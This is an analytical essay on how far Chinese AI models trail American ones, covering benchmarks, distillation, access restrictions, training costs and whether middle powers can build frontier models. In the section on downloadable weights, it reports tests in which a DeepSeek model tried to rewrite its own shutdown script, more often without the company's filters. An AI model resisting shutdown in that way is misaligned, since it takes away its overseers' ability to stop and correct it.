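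Epoch AI's figures show a similar discrepancy. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points, since January. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. The frontier may have risen faster than usual in early 2026, or those jumps may explain the discrepancy. Either way, a difference of two or three months between published estimates means little.

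Percentages are a worse measure of the gap, because their size depends on where the scale starts. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, a record low by its measure, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. DeepSeek V4's score was 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's on CAISI's scale, but if CAISI had added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would have been 20 per cent, with no change in what either model could do.

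### Why real work may show a wider gap

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. They disagreed mostly because they used different tests.

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
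| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

A model may do well on public questions because its training data contained them, or because its developer chose training methods that raised those scores. The public tests in the table are also easier for the best models, and two models that both score close to 100 per cent cannot have very different scores. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CAISI's hacking test, scoring 32 per cent against 71, even though the challenges came from a university's public platform, so the gap between models probably depends on a test's difficulty as well as its secrecy.

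CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in an American lead. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, likewise found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Newspapers were reporting a record-low gap that same month.

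As in a laboratory project, small differences at each step add up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, they would score one percentage point apart on a test of single questions, but the first would complete a hundred-step task 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent.

This may be part of what happened in late 2026. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis grew from 4 points in January to 18 on 8 December, when American companies held the whole top ten. The two figures are not directly comparable because the index changed between those dates. Questions that are not public now make up 60 per cent of it, and complex agent tasks 55 per cent. The last 6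 points of the widening, which are harder to dismiss, came in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

Price can also change how models rank for a customer. In the spring, DeepSeek V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. But a cheap model can be expensive to use if it needs many attempts. Huxiu reports that by December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while a much stronger OpenAI model cost $1.01.

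All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. DeepMind finished its answer to GPT-3 in December 2020 but published it a year later, so anyone who counted published models in mid-2021 would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. Comparisons in 2026 could similarly underestimate the American lead, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models.

### What let Chinese developers keep up

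Published methods helped DeepSeek catch up. Its V3 model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights on any one piece of text, so each step takes much less calculation. Grogan points out that V3's main efficiency techniques were in the public literature and that several came from American researchers. Other developers could read the same papers, including Mistral, France's best-known. Mistral's Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142 for DeepSeek's updated R1 the same month. The comparison is rough because Medium 3 was not Mistral's attempt at the largest possible model, but published methods alone do not put a company at the front.

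DeepSeek caught up partly through its own research. It produced R1 within months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, without a published method to follow. But like the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, DeepSeek's researchers knew their goal was achievable, so they knew where to focus their effort.

Experienced staff are harder to count. The clearest case of know-how moving with people is in the United States, where former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. The evidence for China is less direct. At least four companies there have held the lead at different times, which would be unlikely if only a few people knew how to train such models. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips shows that the same staff can struggle when the equipment changes.

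The most puzzling part of the catch-up is how little compute Chinese developers seem to have needed for training. The table gives Epoch's estimates of training compute, in trillions of trillions of calculations.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
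| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 and performed far better. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher. Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if the estimates are far off, both models used much more compute than the Chinese models.

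The table does not show that Chinese developers had all the compute they needed, because it leaves out the chips they also need to test ideas, create training data and serve customers. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American company has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own AI, Claude, has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. If AI systems do more of the research, a company short of chips will also be short of research labour, and the compute gap could matter more than it did in 2025.

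### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of problems and trains its own model to produce similar answers. When the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the answers serve as worked examples that would take human experts years to write. The weaker model's training bill does not include the compute that went into the stronger model, so distillation could explain some of the low figures in the table.

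OpenAI and other American developers have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models in breach of the terms of service. DeepSeek has said that it did not train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though text it gathered from the web may have included some output from OpenAI's models. Defenders of the Chinese companies say that distillation is a standard technique, and that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Some American models have also been trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example.

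Outsiders cannot determine how much distillation took place, because only the companies have records of who queried their models and what they asked. How much it helped is also uncertain. Distillation works best for developers that are behind, since it requires a better model that is already on the market, and it cannot explain the parts of R1 that DeepSeek developed itself.

If distillation were the main reason Chinese models stayed close, blocking it should widen the gap. American companies clamped down on it in 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and blames the crackdown, export controls and immature chip systems. Huxiu also blames the lack of compute and the limits on distillation. The widening gap fits the distillation explanation, but American companies were releasing new models unusually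 fast at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which cause mattered most.

### Paid services, restricted releases and downloads

A customer can get access to a finished model in three ways, and they differ mainly in who can take it away.

| | What the customer gets | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service | Answers from a model on the developer's computers | The developer or its government, at any time |
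| Restricted release | The same, but only for customers the developer selects | The same, and most people never get access |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | Nobody, once the customer has the copy |

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The company wanted these organisations to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Other customers may have had the money and the engineers to use it, but they had no access. Rivals without access could not distil the model, because they could not query it.

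On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the government's new role in such releases as a licensing system in practice. Customers' skills and equipment had not changed, so anything they could no longer do was due to the loss of access alone. A customer that had built its business around one of those models would have needed a substitute immediately.

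Grogan argues that this risk makes open weights attractive to governments, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds. However, a supplier can still withhold the weights of later models. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for approving a model's paid service and its downloadable weights separately, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas of risk: hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open model in all four areas, DeepSeek can release it as usual. If a model matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release the weights only after an analysis shows a margin of safety.

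DeepSeek makes the distinction because the safeguards on its servers are not included with the weights. In tests by the research group Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the company's filters and 40 per cent without them.

Governments may also restrict access to open models. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would be approved automatically. In the United States, an order from the Department of Homeland Security limits civilian federal agencies' purchases of DeepSeek's models. A federal office may therefore not be allowed to buy a product based on these models, even though it could download the weights from the internet.

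### What the weights leave out

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately, study how it works and train it further for a particular job. A hospital group, for example, could adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone. Further training costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a small company can build a useful specialised product on a model it could not have developed itself. It can also distil the model freely, because no supplier can cut off its access.

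The weights are less help to someone who wants to build a better model. Like the blueprints of a stealth fighter, they leave out the failed experiments. They also don't show how the developer chose the data or rescued a training run that went wrong. Developers can publish some of this missing knowledge. Meta released its training code for OPT-175B and the team's logbook of crashes and restarts, and DeepSeek has described its methods in technical reports. Readers still need chips to try those methods and people who can tell why an attempt failed.

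Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025, yet nearly all the strongest models of late 2026 came from American and Chinese companies, most of which were already training large models before R1 appeared. This is consistent with the view that capacity, as well as access, limits who can catch up. However, some other countries may not have tried, since a free model gives them less reason to build their own.

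A downloaded model also falls further behind the frontier over time. If a government downloads a model that is four months behind, and can neither improve it nor get a newer one, the government will be sixteen months behind a year later.

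## Estimating which actors could develop advanced AI

A government that can only download models falls steadily further behind, so it may want to train its own. Analysts can estimate whether it could do so, and how soon, much as the CIA did for nuclear weapons in 1957. They define success and set a deadline, list the actors that might try, work out what success requires, and determine which actors have it or could get it in time.

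### The capability, the date and the candidates

"Advanced AI" is too vague a term for estimating who could develop it. A workable target is to train, by the end of 2028 and without using anyone else's weights, a general-purpose model that performs as well as the best one on sale in December 2026. The arithmetic is easy because this target is fixed, but a company could reach it in 2028 and still be well behind that year's leaders.

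*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) quotes CNAS figures showing that all fifty top-ranked models come from American or Chinese developers. A list of candidates drawn from that ranking would repeat the mistake of the 1960 nuclear forecast that left out Israel. A safer list would include anyone who could raise the money or get help. Four kinds of actor cover most of the range: a leading American company, a leading Chinese company, a middle power (a state with money or skill but no frontier developer) and a small private group.

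### What a frontier training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years. On that trend, it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. But a chart of Epoch's data on Dror Poleg's site Old/New shows the record cost rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubling each year. Either growth has slowed or the data lack some recent models, about which developers publish little.

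The cost can also be worked out from the amount of calculation. If a run needs $F$ operations, and each chip can do $S$ operations a second, achieves a fraction $U$ of that speed and rents for $P$ dollars an hour, then

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{S \times U \times 3600} \times P$$

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 30 per cent of full speed and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $940 million. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about $120 million. Both estimates are speculative, but $500 million is a reasonable round figure for a frontier training run.

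The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares.

| Company | Research and development compute in about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
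| Zhipu (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% |

A follower should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Zhipu's does not, and data from three companies with wide error margins can't settle the question. Either way, an actor with $500 million in total cannot spend all of it on a single run.

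### Chips, power and experienced people

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Renting is cheaper than buying because a training run uses only part of a cluster's life. If a $4 billion cluster lasts four years, a six-month run accounts for about $500 million of its price.

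A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Even a developer with enough money may be unable to fill it with chips, because chip production had become a binding constraint by May 2026 (CNAS, 2026). The price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent that year, although each new generation of chips does more work per dollar.

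Expensive electricity raises the cost of a data centre only modestly. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the price of equipment spread over the equipment's life, and all its running costs make up about $0.9 billion of that. Even if electricity made up all the running costs, doubling its price would add only about a tenth to the total. This supports the conclusion of the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* that a country gains more from connecting data centres to the grid quickly than from cheap energy or tax breaks.

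The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, though some of their chips are in other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that divided countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Only 30 countries had public cloud sites with AI chips of any kind.

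Experienced staff are harder to count. In spring 2026 Anthropic had annual revenue of $30–45 billion, or about $14 million per employee, which implies two to three thousand employees. A middle power could easily pay that many people but would struggle to find them. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In Cottier's study of GPT-3 and similar models, salaries were about a sixteenth of spending on compute. The two studies counted costs differently, but skilled staff have probably become more expensive.

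Meta is the best evidence that skill can be the bottleneck even for a very rich company. At the end of 2025 it owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, yet it was trying to catch up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes enormous pay offers and Mark Zuckerberg delivering soup by hand to researchers he wanted to hire. The comparison with OpenAI somewhat overstates the computing power Meta had for developing AI, since about half its chips were used to select posts and advertisements for its social networks.

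Other countries may find it easier to recruit AI researchers in future. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025. But researchers who stay at home may never have worked on a frontier training run.

### The access effect and the performance effect

These thresholds change quickly. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such falls in cost affect the distribution of AI.

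An investment of $i$ dollars buys a quantity of computing $b = f_h(i)$, where $f_h$ describes how much calculation a dollar buys. Training turns this into performance $p = f_a(b)$, where $f_a$ describes how good the algorithms are. Together,

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

Compute efficiency, $f_c$, improves when either chips or algorithms improve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, including for the richest developers.

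Suppose training a model with a given capability costs $1.5 billion today, and training efficiency triples every year. A company that spends $500 million on a run could reach that capability in one year, a company that spends $50 million in about three, and a group with $500,000 in about seven. The first company stays ahead as the capability spreads, because when the second company reaches it, the first can already train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much compute as the capability needs.

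Actors with less money can catch up with richer ones on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task no longer brings any useful improvement. A bigger budget remains useful in contests such as share trading or lawsuits, where being slightly better than an opponent may be worth a great deal.

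Pilz and colleagues began by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods and that actors use only models they train themselves. They then relaxed each assumption. Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap between them and other actors. For example, OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Paid services and open weights narrow the gap for actors who want to use advanced models, but do not enable them to develop their own.

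Even published methods may help well-funded actors more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a tiny training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. The experiments were far smaller than any commercial model, so applying the result to frontier models requires a very large extrapolation. If the result does hold there, an actor with a small budget gains less from such a method than the leader does.

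### How long until an actor can match today's frontier?

Let $C$ be the cost of a frontier run today, $B$ the amount an actor can spend on one, and $e$ the number of times cheaper the same performance becomes each year. After $t$ years the run costs $C/e^t$. The actor can afford it when this equals $B$. Adding $d$, the years the actor needs to absorb the methods, gives a total wait of

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(e)} + d$$

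Suppose $C$ = $500 million, $B$ = $50 million and $e$ = 3. If the actor already knows the methods, the wait is $\ln(10)/\ln(3)$, or about 2.1 years. If it needs two years to learn them, the wait is 4.1 years. The formula adds the two delays, which suits an actor that starts learning only once it can afford the run. An actor that learns while it waits for costs to fall waits only as long as the longer delay, 2.1 years here.

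The budget and the cost have to cover the same things. If the $50 million must also pay for experiments, leaving only a fifth for the final run, $B$ is $10 million and the wait before any learning is 3.6 years.

These inputs are illustrative, and the most uncertain is $e$, which combines gains from better software and cheaper chips. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Estimates of the software gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, suggests 60 times, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

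| Yearly software gain | $e$, with cheaper chips | Wait at a tenth of the frontier budget, if $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Ho's low end) | 3 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times (top of the safety report's range) | 9 | 1.0 year |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 15 | 10 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 89 | 6 months |

The illustrative value of 3 is therefore at the cautious end, but older evidence supports it. Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute for its copy of GPT-3 as OpenAI had spent on the original 23 months earlier, which implies $e$ = 3. The copy was worse than the original, so the true figure may have been lower.

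Recent history suggests a much higher value. The best Chinese companies have trained with roughly a tenth of the leader's compute and caught up about seven months later, which implies a gain of about 50 times a year if $d$ is zero. Some of this probably comes from distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the training compute. An actor without access to leading models could not make such savings and should expect a lower $e$, so the estimate depends on access even though the formula does not show it.

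There is also little reason to expect efficiency to improve at a steady rate. Ho points out that a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data. The direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give yearly gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

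By contrast, the cost of today's frontier AI, $C$, has little effect on the wait. If $C$ were $1 billion instead of $500 million, the wait would rise by about eight months with $e$ at 3 and three months with $e$ at 15. An error of two years in $d$ would matter much more, and there is little evidence on $d$. DeepSeek needed a few months to produce its own reasoning model, while Meta needed nearly two years to copy GPT-3. Both companies had strong engineers, and for an actor without them $d$ has no obvious upper limit. Libya's experience with centrifuges is an example.

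### The frontier moves in the meantime

The actor in the example still has $50 million when it reaches the December 2026 frontier early in 2029. By then, a frontier training run costs $6.9 billion if leading companies' spending per run has grown 3.5-fold each year, or $2.1 billion if it has only doubled each year.

The gap can also be put in years. Let $g$ be the yearly growth in the leader's spending. An actor that always spends the same fraction of the leader's budget, and has no trouble with the methods, stays behind by

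$$L = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(g \times e)}$$

With $g$ at 3.5 and $e$ at 3, an actor that spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about one year behind. That may be acceptable, but the actor has to multiply its budget by 3.5 every year to keep the gap at one year. If its budget stays constant, it starts one year behind and is 2.1 years behind by the time it reaches the leader's current level.

The leading AI developers cannot keep increasing their compute at the current pace for long. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about five times a year since 2020, and five more years of that would multiply it by roughly 3,000. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will be using about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow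 only as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the growth stops, a follower with a steady budget will stop falling further behind.

### Four actors judged against the target

The budgets below are for a single final run. The first is what OpenAI could comfortably spend, the second follows from the Chinese companies' accounts for 2024–25, and the other two are assumptions.

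| Actor | Budget | Wait if $e$ = 3 | Wait if $e$ = 15 | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American company | $500 million or more | None | None | Chips and power |
| Leading Chinese company | $30 million | 2.6 years | 1.0 year | Chips |
| Middle power, modest programme | $50 million | 2.1 years | 10 months | Staff |
| Small private group | $1 million | 5.7 years | 2.3 years | Money |

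All these waits leave out $d$.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $500 million training run would use 1 per cent of that budget. But OpenAI and its rivals do not have enough chips in working data centres. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It was so short of chips that it rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

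A leading Chinese company will very probably hit the target by the end of 2028. It has the staff, and its $d$ is close to zero. The $30 million is slightly generous for 2024–25, because MiniMax and Zhipu each spent about that much on all their final runs in a year, but their budgets have probably grown since then. Chip supply is the more immediate limit, though money could become a problem too, as China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

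The formula is not very informative about a rich middle power such as the United Arab Emirates. The country has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, so it can already match $C$ and its whole wait is $d$. It has some experience from producing the Falcon family of open-weight models, and it has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. It can build the site and assemble a team at the same time, so $d$ depends on whichever takes longer. A large data centre takes about two years, so the end of 2028 is possible but tight. That date also depends on the American government, which allowed the Emirates to have the chips on condition that it limited its cooperation with China.

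A middle power with $50 million per run and no experienced team would probably miss the date. To meet it, the country would need both a high $e$ and a very quick start.

The private group will miss it unless $e$ is well above Ho's best guess. The group would also have to do in its first few attempts what EleutherAI, a capable collective, failed to do with GPT-3. It is in a far better position to use advanced AI than to develop it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models which run on a consumer's graphics card reach frontier performance within about a year.

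As with the nuclear forecasts, these results are an upper limit on how many actors will succeed. Many actors that could train such a model will not try, because they can rent or download one.

### Theft, pooling, seizure and new methods

A forecast based on which actors can train a frontier model will miss some that could steal one. Pilz and colleagues think that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of leading models. A thief who stole a nuclear weapon design still had to make the fissile material, which was the expensive part. Stealing a model's weights avoids the training cost and most of the learning needed to produce that model, so the thief needs only the chips to run it. But a stolen model falls behind the frontier, just as a downloaded one does.

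Several countries could pool their budgets. Ten states with $50 million each could immediately afford a $500 million training run, which saves each of them 2.1 years of waiting if $e$ is 3 but only ten months if $e$ is 15. Negotiating over the site, staff and contracts could easily take longer than that. Pooling makes more sense for staying near the frontier year after year than for reaching it once. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, while Colossus 2 has about 550,000. Splitting the European chips among several sites may help win political support, but it limits the size of any one training run.

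A government could also take over its companies' resources. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the United States has about 72 per cent of the total. If the US government used every American chip for one project, that project could have five to seven times as much compute as OpenAI had. A state that hosts foreign data centres could seize them and gain chips it was never allowed to buy. Either government would gain access much faster than capacity, since the engineers might resign and a foreign supplier would stop providing repairs and software.

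A new method that was ten times cheaper would cut 2.1 years from every follower's wait, with $e$ at 3, if everyone could use it, but would lengthen the leader's advantage if the leader kept it secret. Assuming a constant $e$ could be badly wrong in any given year, because past progress came largely in a few jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team which found that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. If that continues, the next one will probably come from a company that already has many chips, though it could spread quickly if published, as the transformer did after Google published it.

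### When AI does the research

AI systems that can do AI research would change the estimate most, because an actor could then use chips to do work that now requires experienced people. OpenAI's researchers are moving in this direction, and the value of their use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports that people working on the company's Codex software completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, because that also depends on choosing better experiments.

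AI systems that do research would help a follower mainly by reducing its learning delay, $d$. Suppose that $d$ is two years and that three quarters of it consists of work that AI can do five times as fast. The delay falls to $2 \times (0.25 + 0.75/5)$, or 0.8 years, and the total wait in the first example falls from 4.1 years to 2.9. Actors with plenty of chips and few experts, such as the Gulf states, would gain the most. China, which has many experts but relatively few chips, would lose some of the advantage that its engineers now give it.

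Leaders would gain too, and perhaps more, because they can use the best models before anyone else and have more chips to run them on. If doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each improvement would lead to a larger one, and a small lead could grow very quickly. Published estimates of this return range from below one doubling to above it. Ho notes that some of them assumed software efficiency improves only threefold a year, which probably made this kind of acceleration look less likely than it is. But if good ideas have to be tested in large training runs, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch, adds that dividing the work among them and combining the results may also slow them down.

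A follower might not be able to get access to AI models that can do frontier research. A company with such a model has good reason to keep it for itself, and a government may forbid its export. Everyone else would then be limited to the help that open-weight models can provide. Automating AI research could therefore let any actor with both the chips and the model turn compute into capacity, while making both harder to get.

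### Should a middle power build its own frontier model?

The case for countries developing their own advanced AI became much stronger in June 2026, when an American government order to Anthropic required a licence for any foreign user of the company's two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, allies included. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, because the United States controlled GPS and could deny it in a crisis, even though it was an ally and the service was free.

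Open weights offer only partial protection. China could restrict future releases, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open models. A country that never trains large models may also lose the ability to judge models trained elsewhere, which is the lockout Cohen and Levinthal described in firms.

A country that builds its own frontier model may still depend on foreign suppliers. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still fills it with American chips. Owning the chips gives it some independence, because a supplier can switch off a service more easily than it can recall installed chips. But chips age quickly, and the country will need permission to buy the next generation.

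The cost also recurs, because a model that matches the frontier in 2028 will be well behind it in 2030, whereas Galileo satellites stay useful for years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for states with little existing capability, and that attempting it would take money from cheaper measures with a higher return.

| Measure | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
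|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign service |
| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign companies |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions a year | Being unable to judge or use what others build |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they total less than the cost of one frontier run. Many uses do not need the best model. In computer security, for example, models that trail the frontier can sort alerts and review code. The argument is weaker where an opponent has a better model, because the opponent may find weaknesses that the defender's model misses.

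Most middle powers would do better to start with the cheaper measures, which address the risk that materialised in June 2026 and build capacity that a later training project would need. A modest training programme can be worthwhile for the same reason, even if its models are a year or two behind. Paying for a frontier model makes sense mainly for a very rich state, or a group such as the European Union, that expects to keep paying and has reason to think it can keep getting chips. The Emirates can afford the continued spending alone, but their access to chips depends on the US government.
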